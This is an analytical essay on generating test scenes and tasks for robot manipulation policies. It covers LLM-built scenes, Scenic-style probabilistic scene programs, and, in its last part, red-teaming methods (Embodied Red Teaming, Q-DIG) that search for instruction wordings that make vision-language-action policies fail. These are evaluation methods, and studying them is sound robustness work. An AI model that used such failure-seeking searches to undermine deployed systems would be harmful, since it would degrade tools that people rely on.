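LADEV is closer to a sweep than it first appears, because people chose the four task types (pick up, move near, put on, put in) and the factors to vary, and limited camera changes to 5° and 5 cm. The language model filled in the objects, positions and wordings. Two of the four task types revealed almost nothing about the effect of changes such as lighting. Every policy averaged below 5% success on putting one object on or in another, so its score could not drop much further.

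### RoboLab's generator on one scene

RoboLab gives the language model more freedom than LADEV does, and its scene generator is a good example of how the work is divided. Yang and colleagues' prompt includes a sample reply with a mug and a plate, which we can follow through the pipeline.

The request consists of a theme, such as "tea time", a target number of objects, and a catalogue of about 300 objects with their names and dimensions. The prompt groups these objects into containers, supports, food, tools and others. The instructions are to cluster objects instead of arranging them in tidy grids, vary their orientations, and include no more than one or two large ones. The prompt also includes a few suggested objects for diversity.

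The sample reply has seven objects: a bowl, a large plate, an apple, an orange, a banana, a mug and a spoon. The language model gives coordinates for the bowl and the plate, about 35 cm apart, and describes the other five objects by their relations to these two. The apple and orange go *in* the bowl, the banana goes *on* the plate, and the mug and spoon are *clustered around* the bowl at a radius of 12 cm.

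A program called the spatial solver turns this into exact poses. It first places the objects that stand directly on the table and checks whether the boxes that enclose them collide. If the bowl is 16 cm wide, the mug is 9 cm wide and their centres are 12 cm apart, they overlap, so the solver pushes them apart while keeping both on the table. If the number of collisions stops falling for ten rounds, it moves all the objects slightly at random and continues. It then tries up to 20 random spots on the plate to find a free one for the banana. For the fruit, it divides the floor of the bowl into a grid and gives each piece its own cell, leaving some pieces out if they would cover more than 80% of the bowl.

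The scene then runs in Isaac Sim for 300 steps under gravity, with no robot moving. If any object moves more than a threshold, typically 2 cm, the system flags it as unstable and writes an error message, for example that the apple fell off the plate and moved 15 cm. The language model receives the message with advice, such as putting more objects into containers or choosing smaller ones, and writes a new plan.

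This division of labour makes sense because language models are good at predicting that a spoon belongs near a bowl but bad at determining whether two rotated boxes overlap, which a short program can calculate exactly. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that put objects into the cells of a grid in a single pass. Across 100 scenes, GPT-4.1 preferred images from the full method 82% of the time. This doesn't establish that the scenes are better tests, since the comparison measured only how they looked to another language model.

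In the table of results, scenes labelled as having 16 to 20 objects averaged about 62 objects, and scenes labelled as having up to five averaged about 13. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. If the counts are right, the generator put in far more objects than the prompt specified, and a tester who wants to control clutter would need to fix that, because clutter lowers most policies' success rates.

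### From a scene to a task

RoboLab generates tasks in a separate step. The prompt gives the language model the objects in the scene with their dimensions, some example tasks, the predicates it can use to build success conditions, sentence templates for the type of task wanted, and constraints on difficulty and feasibility. For our scene, the model might return the instruction "put the mug on the plate" with code that checks whether the mug is on the plate. A program then checks that the code has valid syntax and refers only to permitted objects, and that any object meant to go inside another is small enough to fit. If a check fails, the model receives its original prompt, its faulty output and the error, and tries again. The tester adds the robot, cameras, lighting and background afterwards, so the same task can be used with different robots.

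None of these checks has a robot attempt the task, and none would detect a banana already lying on our plate. The mug may fit beside the banana, or it may end up tilted against it in a way that the success condition doesn't recognise. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated scenes from videos of real ones. Its prompt tells the model to propose only goals that require a change to the scene, to avoid simpler mistakes such as asking for a pear to be put into a bowl that already holds it.

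Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to write 812 tasks for 59 scenes, in seven categories such as colour, counting and sorting. Another run of o1 judged 76% of the tasks fully consistent with their success conditions, and Yang and colleagues warn that people still need to review generated scenes and tasks. They report no robot policy's results on these 812 tasks. Every published RoboLab success rate, including π0.5's 28.0%, comes from the 120 handmade tasks, as does the close agreement with RoboArena's ranking of real robot policies.

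### SceneSmith and whole rooms

RoboLab's scenes are tabletops, while *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates whole rooms and houses, which matter for robots that have to open cabinets and move around. The paper argues that most simulated rooms are too empty, whereas a real kitchen cabinet is packed with plates, bowls and glasses.

To test a robot on "find a fruit and place it on the table", a language model first writes several descriptions of rooms in which the task makes sense. SceneSmith then builds each room in stages, from walls and doors to furniture, wall and ceiling fixtures, and the small objects on each surface. At every stage, a designer agent changes the scene, and a critic agent scores the result and writes comments. An orchestrator agent decides whether to continue, and returns to an earlier version if the scores fall.

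SceneSmith creates most of its objects on demand. To make a mug, for example, an image model draws it, other models cut it out of the picture and reconstruct its 3D shape, and a vision-language model estimates its mass and friction. Objects with moving parts come from an existing library, because Pfaff and colleagues found that current methods don't reliably generate working hinges and drawers. A final step separates overlapping objects and lets everything settle under gravity.

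Generated objects are useful for testing because a policy can't have been trained on those exact objects. They also seem to improve the scenes. In a study with 205 participants, SceneSmith's standard scenes, which use generated objects, were judged more realistic than scenes filled with library objects 64% of the time. Removing the critic cut the cost by 70% with no detectable difference in realism, but the rooms had 24% fewer objects. SceneSmith won 92% of realism comparisons with five other room generators, and its rooms averaged 71 objects, compared with 11 to 23 for the others.

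An evaluator agent, rather than a hand-written success condition, decides whether the robot did its job by querying object positions in the simulator and looking at rendered images. This allows open-ended tasks, but the same final state might not always get the same verdict. The evaluator agreed with human labels in 99.7% of 300 cases, but one that always answered "not done" would have agreed in about 90%, because 100 of the cases were scenes in which the robot had not yet moved and most of the others were failures.

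Pfaff and colleagues tested a model-based pick-and-place policy, which plans its movements instead of learning them from demonstrations. It succeeded in 16% of 100 generated scenes, and a deliberately weakened version succeeded in 12%. That gap is too small to support their conclusion that the pipeline can detect meaningful differences between policies. Even if the weakened version succeeded only where the standard one did, their results differed in just four scenes, and if the two were equally good, all four would favor the same version one time in eight. The paper also shows a learned policy that had never trained on SceneSmith data moving an apple from a bowl to a cutting board in a SceneSmith scene, but gives no success rate for it.

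### Comparability, labour and shared training data

Generated tests can still give comparable scores, because a tester can generate a suite once, save it and run every policy on the same files. Defenders of the sweep can object more strongly that failures on generated tests are harder to trace to a cause. The best reply is probably to combine the methods. When a policy fails in a generated scene, a tester can sweep the lighting, cameras and positions in that scene, and RoboLab supports such changes for any task.

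The savings in labour may be smaller than they seem. According to Yang and colleagues, a person can make a RoboLab task in minutes by dragging objects onto a table and typing an instruction. At ten minutes each, 812 tasks would take about 135 hours to make by hand. At two minutes each, the same number of generated tasks would take about 27 hours to review. Generation saves time, but writing a suite by hand is still practical. The advantage is greater for furnished houses, which take longer than ten minutes to build by hand.

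A newer problem is that developers also train policies on generated tasks. Qwen-VLA was trained partly on RoboInf's scenes, and DemoFoundry's demonstrations come from one of the strongest language models available. If testers use a similar model to write their test suite, it may generate the same sorts of breakfast table that the policy was trained on, and the success rate would then be a poor measure of performance in real kitchens. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

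### Which learned policies have faced generated tasks

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists more than a dozen systems that generate or edit scenes in simulators including Isaac Sim, MuJoCo and Drake. The table covers the systems described here that propose manipulation tasks or build scenes for them.

| System | Main purpose | Learned policies on its generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GenSim | Training | Trained on them, then scored on hand-written and real tasks |
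| RoboGen | Training | Learned them by reinforcement learning |
| GenSim2 | Training | One policy trained and scored on 24 of them, then run on eight real tasks |
| LADEV | Testing | Seven existing VLAs scored on over 4,000 scenes |
| AnyTask | Training | Trained on them, then run on a real robot |
| RoboInf | Training | Its rollouts are part of Qwen-VLA's training data |
| DemoFoundry | Training | Supplies demonstrations for training |
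| SimFoundry | Training and testing | π0.5 fine-tuned on 13 of them, then run in simulation and on a real robot |
| RoboLab | Testing | No published rollouts on the 812 generated tasks |
| SceneSmith | Training and testing | Shown in example rollouts, without success rates |

Of these ten, only LADEV has published success rates on generated tests for policies that had not trained on the generator's output. Its VLAs date from 2024 or earlier, and people chose its four types of task. So there is little direct evidence here for the most attractive part of the case, that a language model will propose tasks people wouldn't have thought of and that these will expose new weaknesses. Running one policy ten times on each of RoboLab's 812 generated tasks could provide some. That would take 8,120 rollouts, fewer than the 13,200 that LIBERO-MOR ran for each policy in its sweep.

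## The case for language models that write distributions over scenes

RoboLab's language model plans one table at a time, so a tester who wants a thousand different breakfast tables needs many plans. Alternatively, the model can write a probabilistic scene program, a short program that describes a whole family of tables, and a sampler can generate as many tables from it as the tester wants. Such a program might place the mug near the middle of the table and the plate 8 to 15 cm to the mug's left, and set the lamp to any brightness between dim and full. Each run produces a different scene.

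As in RoboLab, the language model decides what belongs on the table and ordinary code computes the exact positions. Before language models could write programs that define distributions over scenes, people wrote them by hand, mostly to test self-driving cars, and most of the evidence for this approach still comes from driving.

### Scenic: objects, specifiers and requirements

In *Scenic* (2019), Fremont, Yue and colleagues present a programming language for writing distributions over scenes. They wanted images for training and testing networks that detect cars. If a program places a dozen cars uniformly at random, some face sideways and others overlap. A Scenic program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, and every run produces a different traffic jam.

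A Scenic program creates objects from classes such as Car. Each class has default values, so a car with no further description stands at a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic. Specifiers override these defaults. The specifier "left of the kerb by half a metre" sets the position of the car's right-hand edge, so the position of its centre depends on the car's width, which depends on the car's model. Scenic works out these dependencies and chooses the model first, whatever order the programmer wrote the specifiers in. Any number in a specifier can be replaced by a range or another distribution.

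Requirements then rule out scenes. A hard requirement must hold in every scene. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, the result is uniform between 0.5 and 1. The sampler enforces a soft requirement with a specified probability p and otherwise ignores it, so the condition holds in at least a fraction p of scenes. By default, Scenic also requires that objects do not overlap and stay inside the workspace.

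Here is a program for our mug and plate in current Scenic syntax. It uses Scenic's 2D mode, which treats each object as a rectangle seen from above.

```
from tableware import Mug, Plate, Jar                   # 9, 20 and 3 cm across
table = RectangularRegion((0, 0), 0, 0.8, 0.6)          # the table top, in metres
workspace = Workspace(table)                            # objects must stay on it
param lamp = Range(0.3, 1.0)                            # brightness
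param cameraTilt = Range(-5, 5) deg                     # a slightly crooked camera
ego = new Mug at (Range(0, 0.25), Range(-0.15, 0.15)),  # the mug, right of centre
    with glaze Uniform('white', 'blue', 'red')          # three equally likely colours
plate = new Plate left of ego by Range(0.08, 0.15)      # a gap of 8 to 15 cm
jar = new Jar in table                                  # distractor, anywhere at all
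require (distance from ego to jar) < 0.1                # keep it close to the mug
```

The "tableware" library is a short file, written once, that lists each object's size and 3D model. "Ego" is Scenic's name for the reference object, which in driving is the car under test. The simulator receives the lamp and camera values along with the positions.

### What a requirement costs

Scenic produces scenes by rejection sampling. It draws every random value in the program, checks all the requirements, and starts again if any fails. This gives exactly the distribution the program describes, but it can waste a lot of computation.

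In the last two lines of our program, for example, the jar can land anywhere on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 m² of table, but the final line accepts it only within a circle of radius 10 cm around the mug, an area of π × 0.1² ≈ 0.031 m². That is about 6.5% of the table, so the sampler needs about 15 draws per scene. Each time it also redraws the lamp, camera, mug and plate, although nothing was wrong with them. The ban on overlaps raises the number of draws to about 28. Since the mug is 9 cm wide and the jar 3 cm, the jar's centre has to stay out of a 12 cm square around the mug's centre, which removes nearly half of the circle.

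A computer makes 28 draws quickly, but the number needed multiplies with each constrained object. If three distractors each had to land within 10 cm of the mug, the sampler would need about 3,600 draws on average, even if overlaps were allowed.

Fremont and colleagues reduce the waste by pruning, which means removing parts of the space that could never produce a valid scene before the sampling starts. They use three kinds:

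- Containment: a car that must fit on the road can't have its centre right at the road's edge, so the sampler shrinks the region by the smallest distance from the car's centre to its side.
- Orientation: if two cars must face in opposite directions and stand within a certain distance of each other, the sampler drops every stretch of road with no oncoming lane in reach.
- Size: if the cars must stand side by side, the sampler drops stretches that are too narrow for all of them, unless there is another road close enough to hold the rest.

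Pruning cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more in some of their scenarios. All the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws per scene, or a few seconds. Pruning would hardly help with our jar. Containment removes a 1.5 cm strip along the table's edges, which only reduces the number of draws from 28 to 26 because the distance requirement causes most of the rejections.

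The better solution is to put the jar next to the mug in the first place. One relative specifier replaces the last two lines of the program:

```
jar = new Jar right of ego by Range(0, 0.04)            # a gap of 0 to 4 cm
```

The jar's centre now lies 6 to 10 cm from the mug's, the two never overlap, and every draw is valid. But the jar is also always directly to the right of the mug, whereas before it could be on any side. A slightly longer specifier brings back the other directions:

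```
jar = new Jar offset along Range(0, 360) deg by (0, Range(0.085, 0.1))
```

This picks a random direction from the mug and a distance of 8.5 to 10 cm, far enough to prevent an overlap in any direction. It still needs only one draw per scene, so both rewrites run equally fast. Both also satisfy the original requirement, so checking only whether the program runs could not distinguish them. But the first would never test whether a robot's gripper can reach past a jar in front of the mug.

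### From one failure to a family of scenes

A scene program can also start from a single failure. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the first paper, describes a spectrum from "a car on the road" through "a badly-parked car" to a car at exact coordinates. A tester can narrow a general program or loosen a specific one.

The 2019 paper shows the second approach. A network had mistaken one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that varied a few features of that scene and kept the rest fixed, and generated 150 images from each program. They then measured precision, the share of the network's detections that were correct. Precision was 33.3% on the original image. It rose to 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied, but only to 50.5% when the background did. After two more rounds of programs, they concluded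 that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the error.

They then replaced 10% of the network's training images with new images of cars close to the camera. Precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image, precision fell to 78.7%. The equivalent for a robot would be to take the scene in which it dropped the mug, vary the lamp, the jar and the mug's position in turn, and see which change prevents the failure. This gives testers much of the benefit of a systematic sweep, because they know what each program holds fixed.

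### Scene programs for manipulation

Scenic's early versions arranged objects on a flat map, which suits driving better than manipulation. *ProbRobScene* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) extended the approach to manipulation in three dimensions. It lets an object have several positional relations at once, such as being on the floor and in front of the table, whereas Scenic allowed only one.

With several relations at once, rejection sampling becomes very wasteful in 3D, so ProbRobScene calculates the permitted region first. Each relation corresponds to a convex region. "Ahead of the plate", for instance, is everything on one side of a plane, which is called a half-space. Any convex region with flat sides is an intersection of half-spaces, so it can be written as Ax ≤ b, with one row of A and b for each side. Suppose that our mug must be on the table and to the right of the plate, whose right-hand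 edge is at x = e. Seen from above, the mug's position has to satisfy

x ≤ 0.4, −x ≤ 0.4, y ≤ 0.3, −y ≤ 0.3, −x ≤ −e.

Each additional relation adds rows. To keep the whole mug on the table, not just its centre, the program subtracts half the mug's width from the table's bounds, so x ≤ 0.4 becomes x ≤ 0.355.

ProbRobScene draws a point from this region with hit-and-run sampling. It starts from any point inside the region, picks a random direction, finds where a line in that direction leaves the region on either side, and jumps to a random point on the segment between. After enough jumps, the point is equally likely to be anywhere in the region.

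The researchers tested this on a task in which two robot arms move a cube from a tray on the left of a table to one on the right. Plain rejection sampling rejected about 213 draws for every valid scene, while their sampler generated 100 scenes without rejecting any. The comparison somewhat overstates their sampler's advantage, because they turned every relation into a requirement for the baseline. A sensible Scenic programmer would avoid that, as we did with the jar. Their sampler also has to reject scenes in which objects collide, which didn't happen in this layout but would on a crowded table.

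The 100 scenes revealed three kinds of failure in a conventional controller, which locates the cube in a camera image and plans a path to it. The controller succeeded in 74 scenes. In 13 it couldn't locate the cube, because an arm hid it or because it was partly out of the camera's view. In 8 it found no path, because the cube was too far from the gripper or too close to the arm's base. In the other 5 the cube was against a corner of the tray, where the gripper couldn't hold it properly. The failures with the cube partly out of view matter even if they could be blamed on the set-up, because the program was the developers' own description of where the robot should work, so either the robot or the description needed to change.

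In *GzScenic*, Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley (2021) connected Scenic to Gazebo, which they describe as the most popular general-purpose robot simulator. Someone can define the cars and roads for a driving simulator once, but robots may work among tractors, shelves or lamps, so GzScenic derives the Scenic classes automatically from Gazebo's own model files. One example program places a mobile robot called Fetch in an 8 by 8 m space with two tables, a bookshelf and a lamp. But GzScenic generates only static scenes and, like Scenic at the time, treats every object as a rectangle on the floor, so it can place tables but is of little use for placing a mug on one of them.

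### How well language models write these programs

A scene program has to run, and it has to describe what the user meant. Nearly all the evidence on these two requirements comes from driving scenarios, in which other vehicles and pedestrians also move.

In *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023), Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes used GPT-4 to turn English descriptions into Scenic programs. They found only 32 driving scenarios with both a description and code, and used 16 as examples for the model and 16 as tests. If a program didn't run, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Once it ran, a person watched the simulation and could ask for changes, for up to five rounds. Eight of the 16 tests succeeded, six in the first round and two in the second. With so few tests, the 95% interval for the success rate is 28% to 72%.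 One of the researchers was also the only judge of the results.

GPT-4 had trouble with details such as which way cars and pedestrians moved relative to each other. A few programs compiled, but their constraints were so tight that the sampler reached its limit of 2,000 draws without finding a valid scene. On our tabletop, a program that required three distractors within 10 cm of the mug would hit the same limit more than half the time.

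Later systems improved the first kind of correctness much more than the second. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) summarise several of them in *David vs. Goliath*. ScenicNL combines several prompting techniques to turn California's reports on self-driving car collisions into Scenic programs, and reportedly produced correct syntax 90% of the time. ChatScene has the language model break a description into parts such as behaviour and geometry, looks up a code snippet for each, and assembles the snippets into a program. When Bauerfeind and colleagues reused ChatScene's programs, they had to correct many that didn't match their descriptions. They also summarise a study by Xu in which a small model trained on this task wrote code that compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% of its programs produced a simulation.

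Bauerfeind and colleagues then compared 13 language models on 30 test descriptions, and had 11 researchers rate the results of five. GPT-4o did best with 52.8 points out of 100, while reference programs, mostly written by people, scored 93.8. Qwen2.5Coder, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score, so a developer can do nearly as well on a local computer. For the smallest of the five, with 1.5 billion parameters, 21 of the 30 simulations ran, compared with 15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the small model's simulations often left out important elements or added things nobody had asked for.

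Across the five models, scores fell from 67% of the available points on easy descriptions to 47% on medium ones and 24% on hard ones. The hard descriptions mostly involve several moving vehicles with complicated behaviour. A mug, a plate and a jar don't move until the robot touches them, so tabletop programs may belong at the easy end. But a tabletop scene consists almost entirely of spatial relations, which are among the things models still get wrong. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to convert collision reports into Scenic programs. Each program took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor corrections by a person, but errors persisted, mainly in "non-trivial spatial relations or complex agent behaviors". A conventional program, rather than a language model, assembled the paper's 200 everyday traffic scenarios from a list of manoeuvres and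 positions.

These results come from models that are at least a year old, and the best current ones would probably do better. None of these studies ran a manipulation policy in tabletop scenes generated by a program that a language model wrote.

### Does the format help?

Some supporters claim more generally that language models are more reliable when they fill in a restricted description than when they write simulator code freely. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compare the two in *IR-SIM*, though for robots that drive around on a flat map and don't handle objects. IR-SIM is a simulator whose scenes are YAML files, which are structured lists of settings. A coding agent had to build 13 scenes, three times each, without running anything, in IR-SIM and in two simulators that need mostly Python code, VMAS and PyRoboSim. In one condition it also had "agent skills" for IR-SIM, a package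 of documentation, templates and tested settings. The table gives the share of scenes that passed every check and the average length of what the agent wrote.

| What the agent used | Valid, Claude Opus 5.5 | Valid, Claude Sonnet 5 | Lines written, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-SIM with skills | 94.9% | 94.9% | 113 |
| IR-SIM without skills | 87.2% | 61.5% | 247 |
| VMAS | 97.4% | 64.1% | 316 |
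| PyRoboSim | 89.7% | 87.2% | 302 |

Without the skills, the restricted format was no more reliable than free code. With the stronger model, plain VMAS code did slightly better than IR-SIM with skills, producing 38 valid scenes out of 39, compared with 37. The skills mattered most for the smaller model. Since the Python simulators had no comparable skills package, we can't tell how well free code would have done with equally good documentation. In Xu's study, Scenic programs compiled 9% of the time when the model saw no examples and about 80% when it saw a few, which also suggests that help in the prompt matters a lot.

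The clearer benefit of the restricted format is that it is shorter. A person can check 113 lines faster than 316, and our ten-line Scenic program faster still.

### What a sampler can't add

Checking the program's ten lines covers every scene it will ever produce. A reader can see that our lamp never goes below 0.3 and that there is never more than one distractor, and can object to either. But if the model confuses left and right in the program, it spoils every scene drawn from it, whereas the same mistake in one of RoboLab's plans spoils only one scene.

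The program also attaches a probability to every scene, so a tester can estimate how often the policy fails across the whole distribution, not just in a list of examples. But that estimate depends on the ranges in the program. Suppose a policy fails whenever the lamp is below 0.4. With our range of 0.3 to 1.0, it fails in 14% of scenes. With a range of 0.1 to 1.0, which a language model might just as easily have written, it fails in 33%. Neither figure is the failure rate in real kitchens unless someone has fitted the range to measurements of them. The tester can still report that the policy fails below 0.4, which doesn't depend on the range.

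The most serious objection is that the sampler varies only what the program leaves open. Our program can generate a million scenes, but each has one upright mug, one plate to its left and one small jar. None has a mug lying on its side, a plate with toast on it or a tablecloth. If the language model writes programs only for tidy breakfast tables, sampling produces more scenes of the same kind. Rejection sampling may make this worse, because a program with loose placement and many requirements is slow or fails outright, and the easiest repair is to specify more of the scene in advance, as in our first rewrite of the jar.

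Supporters can reasonably answer that the model can write hundreds of programs with different objects and arrangements, and the sampler can fill in the rest. But needing many programs takes away most of the appeal of unlimited sampling. Suppose that a tester can run 1,000 rollouts, and that the policy's success rate averages 50% but varies between programs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Ten programs with 100 scenes each estimate the average to within about 13 points at 95% confidence, while a hundred programs with ten scenes each estimate it to within about 5. Drawing more scenes from the same ten programs would barely help, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten. On these assumptions, the tester should use the rollouts on more programs, which means someone has to check a hundred programs instead of ten.

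Sampling more scenes from one program helps answer questions about that program, such as how close the jar can stand to the mug before the robot knocks it over. Random sampling finds such limits slowly if failures are rare. The later version of Scenic can therefore let VerifAI choose some of the values. VerifAI is a toolkit whose samplers learn from earlier simulations and concentrate on values that tend to cause failures. This search also stays within the program's declared ranges, so it can find the worst place for the jar but will never test a mug lying on its side.

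## The case for steering by failures: rewritten instructions

Most of the generators described so far write their tests without using the policy's results. LADEV, for example, would have produced the same 4,000 scenes however well the policy performed. Some researchers think this wastes rollouts and that the generator should use the policy's failures to choose its next tests, as a human tester would. If "put the mug on the plate" works and "pop the mug on the plate" doesn't, a tester will probably try more slang. Researchers often call this approach red teaming, a term for looking for a system's weaknesses by acting as its attacker.

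Instructions are the easiest thing to vary in this way. The scene and the success condition stay the same, so nobody has to check that a new mug stays upright or write new code to score the rollout. If the success rate drops by more than chance would explain, the new wording caused the drop.

### How much the wording matters

Policies learn from instructions that vary little in wording. LIBERO has one instruction per task, shared by all of that task's demonstrations. In DROID, a large dataset of real robot demonstrations, each recording has at most three instructions. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several widely used datasets in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* and found that the language in them has little variety.

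*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) measured how rewording instructions affects two policies. π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in all 50 rollouts when told to "switch on the stove", but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate of π0.5 by 56 percentage points and that of π0 by 19. In one case, writing "pepsi" without its capital letter raised the success rate by 44 points.

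The effect depends on whether the policy was fine-tuned on the task. On LIBERO tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, convoluted wording cut its success rate from 97% to 47%. On tasks outside that data, its success rate was 52% with the standard wording and 48% with the convoluted wording. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where it has been trained to. If so, a policy can pass a test of rewordings by ignoring the instruction, and testers should also try a few instructions that require different behaviour.

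RoboLab still has the broadest result on vague wording. In it, π0.5 fell from 28.0% with the default instructions to 15.3% with vague ones. With ten rollouts on each of the 120 tasks, the drop is far larger than chance would explain. A vague instruction, like some of LIBERO-MOR's shortened ones, can leave even a person guessing, so it seems too strong to argue, as Yang and colleagues do, that a truly generalist policy should do equally well however the instruction is phrased. The 12.7-point drop therefore includes both cases where the policy misunderstood the instruction and cases where nobody could have understood it.

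### Embodied Red Teaming

The instructions in these experiments did not come from a search for failures. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, introduced such a search for robot policies. They look for N instructions c₁ to c_N that minimise

R(π, c₁) + … + R(π, c_N) − Div(c₁, …, c_N),

where R is the policy's success rate with an instruction and Div measures how much the instructions differ from one another. Every instruction must come from a feasible set, which means that the robot can carry it out in the current scene and has been trained on that sort of task. Each part of the objective rules out a cheap answer. Without Div, the best solution could be N copies of one bad sentence, and without the feasible set it could be gibberish.

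They approximate this objective with a loop, which I'll illustrate for the task of opening a drawer:

1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene, the bare task label "open_drawer" and a request for, say, ten instructions. The prompt asks for instructions that describe the task correctly, sound like something a user might say, and challenge the robot.
2. It writes five such sets, and a program keeps the set whose members differ most according to a text-embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
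3. The policy attempts the task with each instruction, and the simulator's success condition scores the rollouts.
4. The instructions that failed go into the prompt as examples, and the loop returns to step 1.

GPT-4o itself doesn't change between rounds. It just imitates a growing list of instructions that worked badly.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the policies date from 2024 or earlier. On CALVIN, a benchmark of 27 tabletop tasks, the 3D-Diffuser policy succeeded in 90% of rollouts with the original instructions and 53% with the generated ones. Its success rate was 66.9% when GPT-4o rephrased the originals without the picture or any feedback. On RLBench, whose original instructions follow fixed templates, its success rate fell from 79% to 3% with the generated instructions. OpenVLA, an early open vision-language-action model, picked up a Coke can in SimplerEnv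 in 76.0% of rollouts with the original instruction and 30.8% with the generated ones.

These numbers give only limited support for steering by failures. Karnik and colleagues skipped the feedback rounds on RLBench and with OpenVLA because the first batch of instructions already caused so many failures. The two largest drops therefore came from a generator that was given only an image and a task label, with no information about earlier failures. They did test feedback on CALVIN, where it lowered the success rate further. The instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of a second policy, GR-1, so they did not merely exploit weaknesses specific to 3D-Diffuser.

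### Quality-diversity search

Embodied Red Teaming can get stuck generating similar instructions. If the first instructions that cause failures happen to contain adverbs, the examples in the prompt will be full of adverbs, and so will the next batch. Choosing the most varied of five batches helps only a little when all five are based on the same examples.

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms designed for this problem. These algorithms divide the possible solutions into kinds and keep the best one found of each kind in its own cell of an archive, whereas an ordinary search keeps only the best solution overall. They repeatedly pick a solution from the archive, change it a little, measure how good the new one is and which kind it belongs to, and store it if the cell for that kind is empty or holds a worse solution.

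Suppose each cell in the archive holds one style of wording and keeps the instruction that makes the policy fail most often. With "Gently put the mug on the plate," the policy fails in 3 of 10 rollouts, and the instruction enters the empty cell for adverbs. "Carefully place the mug on the plate" replaces it because the policy fails in 6 of 10. With "Pop the mug on the plate, mate," the policy fails only once, so an ordinary search would drop the instruction, but it gets its own cell as the first casual wording. In the next round, a language model may turn it into a different casual wording that makes the policy fail 8 times in 10, so keeping a weak instruction can lead to a strong one. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses the same method to search over scenes.

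Q-DIG, which Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) present in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, applies this to instructions. Its archive has eight cells:

- step-by-step instructions
- uncommon vocabulary
- a tone suited to addressing a person
- vague adverbs such as "carefully"
- needless detail about how to move
- verbose wording
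- casual wording or slang
- references to senses the robot may lack

Five of these styles come from failures that Karnik and colleagues described, and the other three from failures that the Q-DIG team noticed. In each round, GPT-4o receives the starting scene and a stored instruction, and rewrites the instruction in a target style. The policy attempts the task with each rewrite, and a language model classifies the rewrite by the style it actually has.

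Q-DIG scores each instruction by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, where p is the policy's success rate with that instruction. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails, so Q-DIG doesn't favor the instructions that fail most often. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score because an instruction that always fails may be unrealistic or may not describe the task, whereas the policy can evidently carry out one that works half the time.

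### What Q-DIG found

Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with Embodied Red Teaming and with plain rephrasing by a language model. On LIBERO, they used the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene, so a policy has to read the instruction to know what to do. In another group of LIBERO tasks, the policies could work out the task from the image alone. The table shows how often three policies succeeded with two new instructions per task from each method, before any retraining on them. Each instruction had 50 rollouts.

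| Source of the instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Plain rephrasing | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| Embodied Red Teaming | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

For the first two policies, the methods that react to failures found wordings that lowered success much more than plain rephrasing did, which is good evidence for steering. GR00T N1.6 did badly whichever method wrote the instructions, so a tester could have found its weakness without any search. Q-DIG did not lower success more than Embodied Red Teaming overall, but it wasn't designed to, since its score stops rewarding an instruction once the policy fails on it more than half the time.

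Q-DIG's clearest advantage is the range of styles it covers. Its instructions covered 97% of the eight styles on LIBERO and 91% on five SimplerEnv tasks, while the other two methods covered between 33% and 39%, or about three styles. But Q-DIG's prompts name each of the eight styles and the other methods' prompts don't, so the gap mostly shows that GPT-4o can follow the request. The three methods scored about the same on BLEU diversity, which measures how much the instructions differ in wording.

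In the user study, 40 people ranked three instructions for each SimplerEnv task, one from each method, by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's average rank was 1.67, ahead of plain rephrasing at 2.10 and Embodied Red Teaming at 2.24. On a separate seven-point scale, Q-DIG beat Embodied Red Teaming by about one point, but its lead over plain rephrasing was not statistically significant. The study compared only machine-written instructions, so it doesn't show that people talk this way. For pushing a Coke can, one of Q-DIG's instructions is "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

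A small test on a real arm, also with the Coke can, suggests that the failures were not artefacts of simulation. The policy attempted the task ten times in each setting with each of four Q-DIG wordings, and succeeded 4, 7, 4 and 10 times in simulation and 0, 8, 5 and 10 times on the real arm. Fine-tuning on Q-DIG's instructions raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on unseen Q-DIG wordings from 63.9% to 88.9%.

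Searching this way takes many rollouts. Q-DIG tests ten new instructions per round, and its published scores for one LIBERO task are consistent with ten rollouts per instruction. At that rate, six rounds take 600 rollouts per task, and π0.5 needed twelve rounds. With only ten rollouts, an instruction can also score high by chance, and the archive keeps whichever instruction scored highest, so some of the stored scores will be too high. Srikanth and colleagues avoid this problem in the table by running each of its instructions 50 times.

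### Training the rewriter

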